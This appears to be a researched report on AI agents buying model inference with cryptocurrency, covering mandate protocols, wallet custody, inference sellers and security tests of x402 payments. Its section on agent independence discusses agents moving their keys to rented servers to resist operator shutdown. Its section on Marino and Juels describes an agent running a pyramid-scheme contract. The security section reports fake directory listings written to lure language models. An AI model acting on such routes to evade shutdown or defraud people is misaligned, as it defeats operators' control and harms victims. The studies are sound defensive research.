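The version of AP2 that Google published in September 2025 records a person's authority in signed documents called mandates. If the person is present, the agent assembles a purchase and the person signs a cart mandate with the exact items and price. If the agent is to buy later on its own, the person first signs an intent mandate, which might allow up to $20 of model calls from a named seller before Friday. The agent attaches this mandate to purchases that meet its conditions. A third document, the payment mandate, shows the card network or bank that an agent took part and whether the person was present.

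If the agent buys the wrong thing, the parties can compare the purchase with the mandate the person signed. A purchase outside the mandate points to a fault in the agent or the seller's checks. The person will find it harder to deny authorizing a purchase that the mandate covers. However, a USDC contract does not check for a mandate, so a validly signed stablecoin transfer goes through with or without one. The mandate therefore offers protection only if a seller or payment company refuses purchases that lack one. *SoK* found no widely adopted reference implementation of AP2 in early 2026.

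Visa's protocol, introduced in October 2025, first establishes the agent's identity. Visa approves an agent's operator and lists the agent's public key in a directory. The agent then signs its web requests, and the seller checks each signature against the directory. The signature covers the seller's web address, a time limit and a label for whether the agent is browsing or buying, so nobody can reuse it with another seller. The request can also include payment information and details that help the seller recognize the customer. The customer authorizes the agent to make purchases by enrolling a card for its use.

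Software without a sponsor has no obvious way to use either system. A program could generate a key and sign a mandate with it, but the seller would have no reason to treat that key as a person's. Visa's system requires an approved operator and a cardholder. A seller that accepts plain x402 payments does not have to ask for either kind of proof.

### Whether a key makes an agent independent

Qu and colleagues treat control of a key as a basis for an agent's independence, because the blockchain's own rules include no way to disable the wallet. They consider such a wallet necessary for an agent to keep operating after its human operator loses interest or disappears.

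If the operator disappears, an agent with a delegated card can pay until the card expires or the bank closes the account. In AgentCore, a Coinbase permission expires within 90 days. Privy's does not expire, but the agent still depends on an open AWS account and on something that keeps creating sessions. A session key on a smart-contract wallet works until its expiry date, if it has one. With self-custody, the agent can keep paying as long as it has money and a running server. Qu and colleagues' argument therefore applies to self-custody, and to sealed hardware or contract wallets in which no outsider holds an overriding key. It would not apply to most wallets that companies sell to developers.

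By Allen and colleagues' distinction, however, a wallet gives an agent automation but not autonomy, because its operator can still shut it down. Even "fully autonomous" often describes an agent with a person in charge. At the highest of *SoK*'s four levels of autonomy, for example, humans still set the agent's goals and constraints.

According to the survey, one real advantage of a blockchain is that it can treat an agent's transaction like anyone else's and make it hard for others to suppress. An agent gets the full benefit only if it can sign transactions on its own. With AgentCore, AWS or the wallet provider can refuse a payment before it reaches the blockchain.

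The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Allen and colleagues are responding to companies that promote wallets for agents, and Qu and colleagues agree that an agent tied to one server stops when that server does. But Qu and colleagues also imagine an agent that rents another server and moves its keys there before it loses the first, in which case money would help it resist shutdown. Allen and colleagues take a similar possibility seriously under the name "unstoppable autonomous agents", and ask how anyone could detect and stop one on infrastructure that no single party controls.

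The survey is right that giving an agent a wallet does not by itself prevent its operator from shutting it down. The operator's ability to do so could matter less if the agent had sole control of its funds and could find hosts willing to accept them. Neither paper reports an agent that has done all of this.

If an agent copies its key to a new server, the old host may keep a copy and can then spend the same balance. A key sealed in hardware avoids this, but the agent can't simply take it along. Qu and colleagues suggest giving each copy of an agent its own wallet. In a variant meant to keep the developer interested, each copy pays a share of any balance above a threshold into a wallet shared with the developer. If the threshold were $200 and the share were half, a copy with $300 would pay in $50. The developer would profit but could not stop the copy by emptying the copy's private wallet.

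### Why access to cryptocurrency might be dangerous

Marino and Juels are less concerned with whether an agent is independent than with what it could do with its money. Their position is compatible with that of the survey by Allen and colleagues, which Juels co-edited, because an agent that its operator can shut down may still do lasting damage first. Marino and Juels base their argument on four properties of cryptocurrency and smart contracts.

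Sovereignty here means that no bank or government controls a point through which every payment must pass. Immutability means that nobody can normally reverse a recorded transaction or alter a deployed contract. Pseudonymity means that addresses are visible but the names behind them are not. A contract can also hold money and release it automatically when its conditions are met, so strangers can do business without trusting each other.

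They derive three routes to harm from these. The first is "autonomy", by which they argue that people may be unable to stop or undo what an agent does with its money. The survey uses the word differently; here it concerns the payments and contracts more than the agent's own ability to survive. "Anonymity" makes a harmful agent hard to identify or even notice. "Automaticity" makes it easier for an agent to recruit suppliers and accomplices, because a contract guarantees their payment. In their running example, an operator tells an agent to increase its holdings, and the agent launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. The contract could keep taking victims' money after someone shut the agent down.

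An agent's sovereignty depends heavily on its wallet. An agent that uses a custodial wallet or AgentCore has little, because a company can refuse to sign its transactions. An agent that holds its own key and bitcoin comes closest to the case Marino and Juels describe, but if it holds USDC instead, the issuer could still freeze the funds. Marino and Juels acknowledge custodial wallets, on-ramps and stablecoin controls as weak points in their argument. They answer that users can often avoid these controls by choosing less strict services, and that an agent could learn to do the same.

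Settled blockchain payments cannot be reversed under any wallet design. Even AWS cannot reverse a USDC payment, so a managed wallet has to prevent losses in advance. Marino and Juels cite an agent called Lobstar Wilde that tried to tip someone $100 but sent tokens worth about $450,000. A firm cap of $1,000 would have stopped that transfer. However, a cap does not stop bad purchases below the limit, and many small mistakes can add up.

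A managed wallet is pseudonymous to someone reading the blockchain, where it looks like any other address. But the provider and AWS have account records that could lead to the developer, and an investigator with legal powers could ask for them. If an agent generated the key on its own server, there may be no such records, although the source of the money or the server's bill might still identify someone.

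Automatic payment matters less for buying inference, because a basic x402 purchase uses no contract to hold the money until the buyer has a satisfactory answer. But such a purchase does let a seller serve a harmful agent without knowing what the buyer is. Marino and Juels raise this case for suppliers of computing power.

They consider the objection that these are familiar cryptocurrency crimes carried out by a new kind of user. They reply that agents can act at greater scale than people and may be misaligned, pursuing goals their developers did not intend. An agent might also seek money as a step towards some other goal. This is a reasonable case for treating agents as a distinct risk, but it rests on argument and a few incidents. The position paper does not measure how often agents cause such harm or how much worse cryptocurrency makes it.

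Marino and Juels propose safeguards including spending limits, wallets that need a human's signature as well as the agent's, and kill switches in contracts that agents deploy. Managed and smart-contract wallets already offer some of these. But Marino and Juels distinguish agents that developers equip with a wallet from agents that learn to use cryptocurrency unprompted. A wallet's limits apply only to that wallet, and an agent that can run code can generate another key without permission. Any money that reaches the new address is outside those limits. They therefore want developers to test all agents for this ability before release, including those never meant to handle money.

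## Inference services that accept cryptocurrency

Many inference sellers now accept cryptocurrency, but they differ in what else they require from the buyer. Some credit the payment to an ordinary customer account. Others keep a prepaid balance for whoever holds a particular key, and a few sell single answers to anyone who pays. The two services that Qu and colleagues name as accepting cryptocurrency for model calls, OpenRouter and AI/ML API, both require registration.

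### Cryptocurrency paid into a customer account

OpenRouter passes requests on to models from many companies and bills the customer in one place. The customer buys credits in advance, and OpenRouter deducts the cost of each call. OpenRouter's *Terms of Service* (2026), last updated on 31 August, require a customer to register before using most features, to accept the terms and to be at least 18. OpenRouter may ask for an email address or other contact details, which is much less than a bank asks for. Anyone who pays in cryptocurrency must also warrant that the money does not come from crime.

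A program could fill in the registration form, but it could not truthfully state that it is 18 years old, and the terms forbid creating a false identity. Paying in USDC changes only how money reaches the account, so in practice a developer would still register and give the agent an API key. The developer is then responsible for all activity and charges under that key, including activity the developer never authorized.

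Software can no longer buy credits through OpenRouter's programming interface, either. Programs used to do this by sending a request to a dedicated web address. According to OpenRouter's *Crypto API*, Coinbase retired the service behind this, so the address now returns the error "410 Gone" and customers have to use the checkout on the website. An agent that can operate a browser might get through the checkout, but only while logged in to someone's account. Some of OpenRouter's software kits may still contain the old purchase function, but that doesn't mean it still works.

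AI/ML API's *Pay for Chat GPT API with Crypto* advertises more than 300 cryptocurrencies but tells buyers to sign up and create an API key before paying. AI/ML API's *Managing Your Subscription* lists a "Growth Crypto" plan with the same limits as the company's Scale plan and a lower minimum payment. The lower minimum helps small buyers but does not make them more anonymous.

A service that a directory lists as "accepts x402" may still require an account. Dria's *Credits* describes an inference service where a program tops up its balance over x402, but the top-up request must include an API key that the buyer already has.

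### Prepaid balances without a named customer

Venice, which sells text, image, audio and video models, lets buyers use a wallet instead of an account. According to Venice's *X402*, the buyer's program requests a top-up, receives a 402 reply with the payment details, and sends USDC on Base or Solana. For later requests, it signs a short login message with the wallet's private key. Each message contains a new random number and the time, and expires after five minutes in Venice's sample code. Venice checks the signature, runs the model and deducts the charge from the balance held for that wallet's address. When the balance is too low, Venice sends another 402 reply.

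Venice says this needs no account, but it keeps a ledger of top-ups, charges and refunds for each address, so the arrangement is perhaps better described as an account without a name. The smallest top-up is $5, according to Venice, and Base warns developers that top-ups are irreversible. An agent that pays $5 and then finds the models unsuitable can spend that credit only at Venice. Venice also says the buyer needs ether or Solana's own currency for network fees, although an x402 facilitator would normally pay these.

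Venice's own token, DIEM, can also fund the balance. A holder who locks up one DIEM gets $1 of credit a day. Qu and colleagues cite a running cost of $1 an hour for one model. At that rate, 24 DIEM would cover an agent's inference for as long as Venice kept honouring the tokens. Someone would have to buy the tokens first, so this replaces the need for ongoing income with a need for money up front.

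The company Alchemy has introduced nearly the same arrangement for selling access to blockchain data. An agent uses its wallet both to identify itself and to pay. If a request needs credit, Alchemy replies with code 402, the agent pays in USDC on Base, and Coinbase's facilitator settles the payment. Alchemy then returns the data and charges later requests to the remaining balance. An agent can start with $1, without signing a contract or waiting for approval.

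The two services work in almost the same way, although Alchemy calls the result an "agentic account" and Venice says that no account is required. Neither sign-up requires the name of a person the seller could contact, bill or sue, which is a more useful test than whether the seller uses the word "account".

PayPerQ's *Terms of Service* make an account optional and allow deposits by card or cryptocurrency. But an outside company processes some deposits, including those in USDC. If its screening flags a payment as high-risk, it may hold the money and require the payer to prove their identity. A buyer who gave no name at the start could therefore have to identify themselves after sending the money, and an agent with no person behind it would be unable to do so.

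PayPerQ's terms also forbid using "automated methods" to generate output, "such as for training other AI models". PayPerQ sells an API and invites customers to build products on it, so the ban can hardly cover every automated call, but the terms don't make clear how much an agent may do.

NanoGPT sells access to models with or without an account. According to its *Deposits (Crypto + Fiat)*, the prepaid balance accepts cards and many cryptocurrencies. A program needs an API key to create a deposit. The minimum deposit is $0.10 for a bitcoin payment over the Lightning Network.

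Routstr is a network of independently run servers, called nodes, that resell model calls for bitcoin. *Routstr*, by OpenSats, which funds open-source Bitcoin projects, says buyers can use the network without an account or a credit card. They pay with ecash from a system called Cashu. A Cashu token is a string of characters that works somewhat like a banknote, because whoever has the string can spend it. In Cashu's *Routstr*, a guest post by the Routstr project, the buyer puts this string where an API key would normally go. Buyers can withdraw an unused balance as ecash, so leaving a Routstr node costs them less than leaving a seller that keeps the deposit.

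### Buying a single answer

A program that pays per request has no prepaid balance to lose. NanoGPT, which also has ordinary customers, describes this method in *Accountless x402 API Payments*. The program sends its prompt without an API key but with a header that requests a price. If the program omits the header, NanoGPT reports a missing key. Otherwise, NanoGPT replies with a quote and the payment methods it currently accepts, which can include Lightning, USDC on Base or Solana, and the cryptocurrency Nano. The program then pays and receives its answer.

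NanoGPT ties each payment to a fingerprint of the original request, the amount and an expiry time, so a buyer can't get a quote for a short prompt and then submit a long one. The basic x402 signature leaves this check to the seller's software.

NanoGPT's quotes for chat are estimates, and it adjusts the charge once the provider running the model reports how many tokens were used. If the model fails after an x402 payment has settled, NanoGPT tries to refund the payment or correct the charge. The buyer has to trust NanoGPT to do this, because the buyer has no account history to use as evidence.

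NanoGPT tells developers to treat an endpoint (a web address that performs one function) as supported only after it passes a live test, and warns that payment methods can vary between versions of the service. It also reports a test from 9 June 2026 in which a program paid $0.0015 in USDC on Solana and received the contents of a web page. NanoGPT published the transaction's identifier, so others can look up the payment. This is better evidence than a directory listing, but NanoGPT ran the test itself, and the test did not involve buying a model's answer.

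Ambient's *Pay per request with x402* offers a similar service. Ambient quotes a price for the exact request and accepts payment in USDC on Solana or Base. It can also stream the answer as the model writes it, while NanoGPT does not yet treat streaming as a stable feature for buyers without accounts.

Agent402's *LLM inference* charges a flat $0.01 per call for GPT-4o mini or a newer OpenAI model, so it doesn't need to quote a price first. Buyers pay over x402 or the Machine Payments Protocol and don't need an API key. Agent402 limits its losses on long requests by capping the prompt at 16,000 characters and the answer at 4,096 tokens.

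BlockRun, through which AWS's customer SpreadX buys model calls, claims to offer a much wider range of models. Pkg Stats' *@blockrun/llm*, a software package index's copy of BlockRun's description, lists more than 40 models, including GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, with a wallet signature as the only login. These claims come from BlockRun itself, but AWS's mention of SpreadX makes it more likely that BlockRun has real customers.

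### The sellers side by side

The table lists sellers by how much they require of the buyer, from most to least. "Not established" means that the sellers' documents cited here do not settle the point.

| Seller | Payment method | Identification asked for | Minimum purchase | Refund rule | Models offered | Date checked, or date of document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | USDC, cards, Alipay | Account, contact details such as an email address, age 18 or over | $5 | Unused credits within 24 hours for cards; never for cryptocurrency | Many, including those of the major AI companies | 25 November 2026 |
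| AI/ML API | Over 300 cryptocurrencies, among other methods | Registration and an API key | Lower for the cryptocurrency plan than for the Scale plan; amount not established | Not established | GPT models and others | Undated |
| NanoGPT, prepaid | Many cryptocurrencies, cards | An API key | $0.10 by Lightning; varies by method | Not established | OpenAI models and others | Undated |
| PayPerQ | Cryptocurrency, cards | None at first; a payment processor may ask later | Not established | None, except for mistaken payments and faults in the service | Chat and image models | 14 November 2026 |
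| Venice | USDC on Base or Solana | A wallet signature | $5 | Top-ups are irreversible | Kimi K2.5, GLM-5.1 and others | Undated |
| Routstr | Bitcoin, as ecash | None | Not established | The buyer can withdraw unused balance | Each node decides; examples include GPT-5 | Undated |
| NanoGPT, per request | Lightning, Nano, USDC | None | The price of one request | Attempted if the call fails after payment | GPT-4.1 nano and others | 14 June 2026 |
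| Ambient | USDC on Solana or Base | None | The price of one request | Not established | Not established | Undated |
| Agent402 | x402 or Machine Payments Protocol | None | $0.01 | Not established | GPT-4o mini and one newer OpenAI model | Undated |

"None" means only that the seller's instructions ask for nothing. A seller can decide at any time to ask for more.

Sellers often change their terms, so any description of them needs a date. *Age Eligibility and Minor Access*, from ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such changes, recorded OpenRouter's minimum age as 13 in June 2026, with a parent's consent required below 18. By the end of August, the minimum was 18.

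Services may enforce their terms more loosely or more strictly than written. OpenRouter's age rule relies on a promise by the user, and a false promise might go unnoticed for years. PayPerQ doesn't ask for a name, but its payment processor might. A page of instructions also doesn't prove that a service works or that anybody uses it. The only way to be sure about a particular seller is to buy something from it. Blockchain records are a better guide to how many listed services are live or earn money.

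### From the buyer to the company that runs the model

Several of these sellers offer OpenAI's models without requiring the buyer to open an account. Someone else holds the OpenAI account and pays OpenAI. Routstr publishes the setup for its nodes, so a purchase can be traced from start to finish.

To get an answer from GPT-5 through Routstr, an agent first needs a Cashu token. It can get one from a mint (a server that issues ecash backed by bitcoin) or from anyone willing to give it one. It then sends its prompt to a Routstr node with the token attached. The agent doesn't need an account to do this because the token is the credential.

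The node redeems the token with the mint and records a balance for the buyer. It then forwards the prompt to OpenAI using the operator's API key. In Cashu's example of how to start a node, the operator enters this key along with OpenAI's web address. OpenAI runs the model and charges the operator's account. The node returns the answer to the buyer and deducts the price from the buyer's balance.

The account holder is therefore the reseller, not the buyer or the buyer's sponsor. OpenAI bills the reseller, which may not know who or what wrote the prompt. If the prompt breaks OpenAI's rules, the reseller's account is at risk, while the buyer can take its remaining ecash to another node.

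Resellers' suppliers try to pass this responsibility on to them. PayPerQ lets customers resell its service provided they remain responsible for their users. OpenRouter also holds customers responsible for the people who use their products, but it forbids them to resell API access. The chat service in Avalanche's tutorial, which relies on OpenRouter, looks like a permitted product. A node that forwarded any request from anyone would be much closer to what OpenRouter prohibits. OpenRouter also says that each model's provider has sole control over access to it, so a reseller can lose a model because of how one anonymous buyer used it.

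The chain can be shorter for an open-weight model, because a seller with its own hardware needs no upstream account for the model. It would still have bills for electricity or rented servers. It therefore looks feasible for software to buy inference without anyone taking responsibility for the buyer, but close to impossible for it to do so with no account holder anywhere in the chain. The reseller carries the risk, presumably for a margin.

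### The same model by card and by cryptocurrency

OpenRouter allows a fair comparison of the two ways to pay, since it charges the same price per token whichever the customer used. OpenRouter adds nothing to the price set by the company running the model and takes its fee when the customer buys credits. The fee is 5.5% by card, with a minimum of $0.80, and 5% by cryptocurrency. If OpenRouter adds the fee on top, the cost of $P$ dollars of credit is

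$$\text{card} = P + \max(0.055P,\ 0.80), \qquad \text{cryptocurrency} = 1.05P$$

At the illustrative prices used earlier, a 500-token answer from an open-weight model costs $0.00175, so $100 of credit buys about 57,000 such calls. The customer pays $105.50 for that credit by card or $105 in USDC. The difference is less than half a percent, whichever model on the service the customer uses.

The $0.80 minimum fee makes small purchases noticeably more expensive by card. The smallest purchase, $5 of credit, costs $5.80 by card and $5.25 in USDC. The minimum no longer applies above about $14.55.

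These figures leave out the cost of getting USDC. Someone who buys it with bank money for a $100 purchase loses the advantage if exchange and network fees total more than 50 cents. An agent that had earned its USDC would not have that cost. Customers who pay in cryptocurrency also can't get refunds, while card customers can get unused credits refunded within 24 hours, though not the fee. Fifty cents seems a small saving for giving up refunds, so price is probably not why people pay in cryptocurrency.

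NanoGPT offers a larger discount, taking 10% off its quote for buyers without accounts who pay over Lightning. In its example, this lowers the price from $0.006 to $0.0054. The discount is relative to other cryptocurrency payments, so it doesn't show that these buyers pay less than card customers.

The minimum purchase may matter more than either fee to an agent that is nearly out of money. With $1 left, it could buy 100 calls from Agent402 but could not buy credit from OpenRouter or Venice.

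## Security tests of machine payments for inference

A seller that serves anyone with a wallet can't later bill a buyer who got an answer without paying, so its only protection is the payment itself. In 2026, several research groups tested whether payment and answer reliably go together, and all of them found cases where they didn't. Usually the seller provides an answer without being paid, but sometimes the buyer pays and gets nothing.

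### Between the check and the settlement

The facilitator's check reserves no money, so x402 has a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, in which a program confirms a condition and then acts on it after it may have changed. Between the check and the payment, the buyer's balance can fall, the authorization can expire, or another request can use the same authorization. A seller that sends the answer during that time can't take it back.

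If several copies of one signed payment arrive before settlement, each can pass the check, and the seller may answer them all. The contract then uses the nonce to let one transfer through and reject the rest, so the buyer pays only once, however many answers the seller sent.

In *Free-Riding the Agentic Web*, Ling and colleagues tested Coinbase's facilitator on Base, using a seller they ran themselves. They sent 20 simultaneous requests in each of 50 rounds, and in 6% of the rounds the seller delivered two answers for one payment. In *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*, Li, Wang and Wang (2026) tested a live service on a test network, where the tokens have no value. They sent one payment 1,000 times at once, and in the worst round the service gave 248 successful responses but collected only one payment.

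Protection against reused payments seems to depend largely on the seller's own software. When Li and colleagues ran a local seller that kept no record of used payments, it answered all 50 copies of a payment. Once it kept such a record, it stopped answering duplicates. Ling and colleagues cite a user's report of the same problem outside the laboratory, where four of five simultaneous requests received the same proof of settlement.

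A seller can go unpaid even when it follows the specification. In *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) modelled x402, the Machine Payments Protocol, AP2 and the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which handles checkout at ordinary merchants. They used Tamarin, a program that searches for permitted sequences of steps that break a stated rule. Of their 86 cases, 46 reproduced known problems or calibrated the method, and 40 were new findings.

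In one example, the specification for x402 payments on the Cardano blockchain recommends that sellers wait for the blockchain to confirm a payment but doesn't require it. A seller may therefore deliver on an unconfirmed payment that the blockchain later drops. When Jiang and colleagues made confirmation compulsory in the model, they used Tamarin to prove that every delivery followed a confirmed payment. These proofs cover specifications, not running services, but the group backed ten of its findings with working code or other executable demonstrations.

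### Fifteen facilitators

Wang and colleagues tested 15 facilitators that together handled 99% of the x402 transactions they observed. Many facilitators keep their code private, so the researchers used tests that didn't require access to it. They acted as both buyer and seller, altered valid payments in ways that should make a facilitator reject them, and compared the facilitator's replies with what happened on the blockchain.

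The results were judged against eight rules. Four require that a payment match the seller's terms, that its signature be genuine, that it be within its validity period, and that the facilitator report success only after settlement. The other four limit what a stranger can make the facilitator do or spend.

The tests found 49 violations, at least one at each of the 15 facilitators. Fourteen failed to screen out payments that were worthless or could not settle, such as transfers of zero. Fourteen also failed to repeat the check properly just before settlement. Wang and colleagues derived 31 vulnerabilities from the violations but validated only six by exploiting them.

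| Type of attack | Validated | Rated high risk |
|---|---|---|
| Getting a service without paying | 2 | 10 |
| Taking the facilitator's own assets | 1 | 0 |
| Running up the facilitator's network fees | 3 | 0 |
| Disrupting the payment service | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 6 | 25 |

In one of the two validated cases of free service, the facilitator reported success for a buyer without enough money. In the other, it accepted a payment it had already settled. In the asset theft case, the researchers got one of the largest facilitators to submit an approval that would have let someone else spend its tokens, but they went no further.

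The ten high-risk cases of free service depend on the seller releasing the answer before the payment settles. An early version of Coinbase's software kit for Flask, a Python web framework, released the answer straight after the check, so a seller using it would lose money whenever settlement failed. The 15 disruption cases are also predictions, because testing them would have drained a live facilitator's funds. The count of 49 violations is more certain because the researchers recorded a reply or transaction as evidence for each one.

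### When the price comes after the answer

A seller that charges for actual use can't settle the payment until it has measured that use. Ling and colleagues tested an inference deployment from Thirdweb, which makes tools for blockchain developers. The buyer approves an allowance, and the seller checks that a small minimum remains. The model's answer then streams before the seller deducts the cost.

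The researchers sent 50 simultaneous requests against an allowance of 10,000 units, or one cent. All 50 ran, producing output worth 47,277 units, but only four settled, for 1,057 units. The unpaid share was

$$1 - \frac{1{,}057}{47{,}277} = 97.8\%$$

In another test, the default settings allowed ten settlements a second but many more payment checks. When 50 requests arrived within a second, the seller answered all of them but collected payment for only five, leaving 87% of the value unpaid. A busy service should have turned buyers away when it reached the settlement limit. Each test involved less than five cents of inference, though software could repeat the requests.

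Ling and colleagues attribute the overdraft to the `upto` scheme itself, because successive deductions from an allowance have no nonce of their own. That is true of the Thirdweb deployment, but Coinbase's version of `upto` allows only one settlement per signature, so reusing a signature for multiple calls should fail. Coinbase's version still doesn't reserve the balance, however, so a buyer could presumably sign several permissions against the same money.

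### Losses on the buyer's side

Anyone who sees an x402 payment message can submit it. On a test network, Li and colleagues submitted a buyer's payment before the seller's facilitator did. The money reached the seller, but the facilitator's attempt failed because the nonce had already been used, so the seller refused the request. An attacker gains nothing directly and pays a network fee of about a cent. The buyer has paid but received nothing, and a program that tries again may pay twice.

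The signature also doesn't identify the service being paid for. Ling and colleagues found that none of Coinbase's four official kits reliably tied a payment to the request it was for. In all 100 test rounds, a payment for one item bought another at the same price. The seller still receives the right amount, so this matters mainly when equally priced services have different access rules or running costs.

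An agent also has to choose a seller, often from a directory. Li and colleagues simulated a directory and added one listing with a description written to attract language models. Three models chose it 69–72% of the time. In a separate test with five fake listings among the language-model services, models chose a fake listing 47–69% of the time, depending on the model. A different directory might rank sellers differently. Still, an agent that pays a fraudulent seller cannot get a chargeback, so directory listings deserve as much suspicion as payment messages.

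### Hidden reasoning tokens

Hidden reasoning tokens cost the seller money, either for computing or in fees to the company that runs the model. If the seller charges only for the visible answer, a buyer can underpay by writing a prompt that triggers long reasoning and a short answer.

Ling and colleagues prove that no such price can be fair to honest buyers while also protecting the seller. Suppose the seller charges $P$ for a particular visible answer. Producing that answer costs between $C_{\min}$ and $C_{\max}$, depending on the hidden reasoning. An honest buyer whose request needed little reasoning pays $P/C_{\min}$ times its cost. A buyer who provokes as much as possible leaves the seller with a cost of $C_{\max}/P$ times the price. Multiplying the two gives

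$$\frac{P}{C_{\min}} \times \frac{C_{\max}}{P} = \frac{C_{\max}}{C_{\min}} \geq 1 + \Theta$$

Here $\Theta$ (theta) is the highest ratio of hidden to visible tokens that the model can produce for the prompt. The price cancels out, so changing it only moves the burden between seller and buyer. At least one of the two ratios must be $\sqrt{1+\Theta}$ or more. The proof assumes that hidden and visible tokens cost the same and that the model could have given the same answer with almost no hidden reasoning.

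For example, a 500-token answer might involve up to 4,000 hidden tokens, so $\Theta = 8$. At 1.5 units per token, excluding the prompt, the answer costs between 750 and 6,750 units. The best compromise is a price of 2,250 units. At that price, an honest buyer may pay three times the cost, or the seller may recover only a third of it.

The reported ratios should be read with caution. Ling and colleagues could not observe hidden tokens, so they estimated $\Theta$ for ten models from published work. Their values range from 1.2 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 14.3 for OpenAI's o3, which puts $\sqrt{1+\Theta}$ between about 1.5 and 3.9. The researchers also report "manipulation ratios" of 35 to 3,213. Each ratio is $1+\Theta$ multiplied by the growth in the visible answer when a prompt is designed to inflate it. For o3, this is 15.3 × 210, or 3,213. They measured visible growth on five models, two of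 them only partly, and found an average factor of 226.

A seller that charges by the visible token would be paid for those longer answers, so the large ratios apply mainly to sellers that charge a flat price per call. In June 2026, Ling and colleagues counted up to 2,835 services in Coinbase's directory that charged a fixed price for work whose cost varies. Such a seller can limit its losses by capping the length of the prompt and the answer, as Agent402 does.

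Sellers can escape the proof by charging for the hidden tokens, as NanoGPT appears to do, but buyers can't check the count. Ling and colleagues mention an auditing method, CoIn, that detected 94.7% of inflated counts, but buyers would need the seller's cooperation to use it.

Their defence keeps prices tied to visible tokens and limits the damage. The seller caps the total tokens in a session, sets a minimum price, and adds a charge to visible tokens for the reasoning they probably required. It also collects payment every 1,000 tokens and stops if a payment fails. The defence added 28 milliseconds to a typical one-second call, or 2.8%, and cut peak throughput by 8.3%. That delay can hardly include waiting for the blockchain at each collection, because the median settlement took 1.1 seconds. Network fees rose by 29.5%, a cost the researchers put at about $0.002 per settlement, which is more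 than the full price of the $0.00175 call in the earlier example.

No attack succeeded in 500 trials, so Ling and colleagues calculate with 95% confidence that at most 0.6% of attacks would succeed. But 200 of those trials appear to have been normal or reasoning-heavy queries. If only the other 300 were attacks, the upper limit is 1%. The claimed fall in an attacker's return, from 8.7 times the outlay to 0.9 times, is a theoretical prediction, not a measurement.

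### What the fixes ask of buyers

A seller or facilitator can make some repairs without any action by the buyer. It can mark a payment as in use when it first arrives and reject any copies, and it can turn requests away when it lacks the capacity to settle them. Li and colleagues also want the buyer's signature to cover the service and the facilitator. This would require changing the payment format, but the buyer would not need an account.

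Settling payment before releasing the answer protects the seller better but is slower. Ling and colleagues suggest that the seller run the model, hold the finished answer, and collect payment before delivering it. This means the buyer can't stream the answer as it is generated. A dishonest buyer can still waste the seller's computing power but won't receive the answer.

The seller must also decide how long to wait for the blockchain to confirm a payment. In tests by Li and colleagues with a new block every two seconds, three confirmations took a median of 6 seconds and twelve took 25 seconds. An agent making 1,000 calls in sequence would wait 100 minutes in total with three confirmations per call. They recommend at least three confirmations even for purchases under $1, which seems excessive for a call costing a fraction of a cent. They estimated that a seller that didn't wait would lose up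 to 5.18% of payments, but this assumes a 5% chance that the blockchain would reverse a payment. They saw no reversals on the public test network.

For answers of unknown length, a contract could hold the maximum price while the model runs, then return the unused amount. This prevents overdrafts but adds transactions, so it suits a long session better than a single call. Prepaid credit, which Venice already requires, removes the gap between checking a payment and settling it, but the buyer again needs a deposit and something close to an account.

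Ling and colleagues also sketch a system in which unknown buyers must lock up money first, while buyers with a good record receive streamed answers before settlement. An agent can create new addresses at will, so a good record would mean little without a deposit or proof of identity. Using only a deposit lets buyers stay unnamed but requires more money up front.

### What vendors have repaired

In January 2026, Wang and colleagues reported their findings to 14 of the 15 facilitators; the other had no practical way to receive a confidential report. By 6 February, Coinbase, PayAI and Mogami had confirmed six distinct vulnerabilities between them and fixed some. The operator with the asset-theft flaw was introducing safeguards. The published results don't show which facilitator broke which rule, so a seller can't use them to choose a safer one.

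Ling and colleagues reported their four types of flaw to Coinbase in November 2025 and to Thirdweb in January 2026. They list two related repairs by developers. A February 2026 repair stopped a Coinbase kit from producing invalid signatures when several calls ran at once. A March repair keeps a 120-second record of Solana payments in progress so that the software can catch duplicates. The researchers call the March repair partial and propose a similar one for Base.

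Li and colleagues also found that Coinbase's contract for `upto` payments accepted a payment only from the facilitator named in the buyer's permission, while a similar contract for `exact` payments accepted one from anyone. They reported the weakness to Coinbase. In September 2026, Jiang and colleagues were still withholding details of their findings because developers had not finished investigating or repairing several of the problems.

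To limit harm, Wang and colleagues sent live facilitators one request every two seconds, apart from a single burst of ten, and Ling and colleagues spent less than $1 on live networks. Both groups tested for free service against sellers they controlled, so their results can't show how many real sellers release answers too early or how much inference buyers have already taken without paying. Evidence of unpaid answers would be in the sellers' own logs, because these answers leave no successful payment on the blockchain.

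## What blockchain records show about real purchases

Anyone can count x402 payments, because each one that settles leaves a public record. Chainalysis, a blockchain analysis company, counted more than 138 million on Base by the end of September 2026. In *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, Grigera Naón (2026) took this and other Chainalysis figures as signs that developers were coming to rely on automated purchases. But in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, a study separate from their security tests, Ling and colleagues found that most x402 payments on Base between 17 September 2025 and 23 June 2026 moved money between linked wallets.

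### Picking out the payments

Blockchain records don't label transfers as x402 payments. On Base, a basic x402 payment looks like any other transfer made under EIP-3009, which lets one party sign a transfer and another submit it. The USDC contract records an `AuthorizationUsed` event for all of these transfers. Ling and colleagues counted a transfer as an x402 payment if it produced this event and was submitted from an address of one of 30 known facilitators. They combined two independently maintained lists of facilitators, which agreed on 29 of the 30.

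The researchers counted 136,708,672 payments that met both conditions, worth $44,121,383.81. All transfers with the event, including those not submitted by a known facilitator, came to 140.3 million and were worth $772 million, so requiring a known facilitator removed less than 3% of the transfers but 94% of their value. Counting all the USDC sent by the facilitators' addresses gives a much larger total of $42.3 billion, because those addresses also handle other business.

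The rule misses sellers that do the facilitator's work themselves. It presumably also misses payments under Coinbase's `upto` scheme, which go through a different contract. A $5 top-up at Venice appears as one payment however many model calls it covers. Purchases with Lightning or ecash don't appear at all. The study therefore covers only one payment method and misses some cryptocurrency spending on inference.

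Solana has no equivalent event, so the researchers counted every USDC transfer for which a known facilitator paid the fee. This gave 49,477,928 payments worth $9.0 million. They treat this count as an upper limit and don't add it to the Base count.

### Three tiers of payment

To find out who was paying whom, Ling and colleagues traced where each wallet's money came from and where it went. They grouped wallets that shared a source of funds, but only if that source funded almost no other wallets. An exchange's customers also share a source, so without this condition they would have counted thousands of strangers as one operator.

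The researchers then put each payment in one of three tiers. They call a payment fictitious if the wallet paid itself or belonged to a group of wallets that only passed money around among themselves. In November 2025, for example, three wallets paid themselves a total of about 27.1 million times, then all stopped within the same two seconds.

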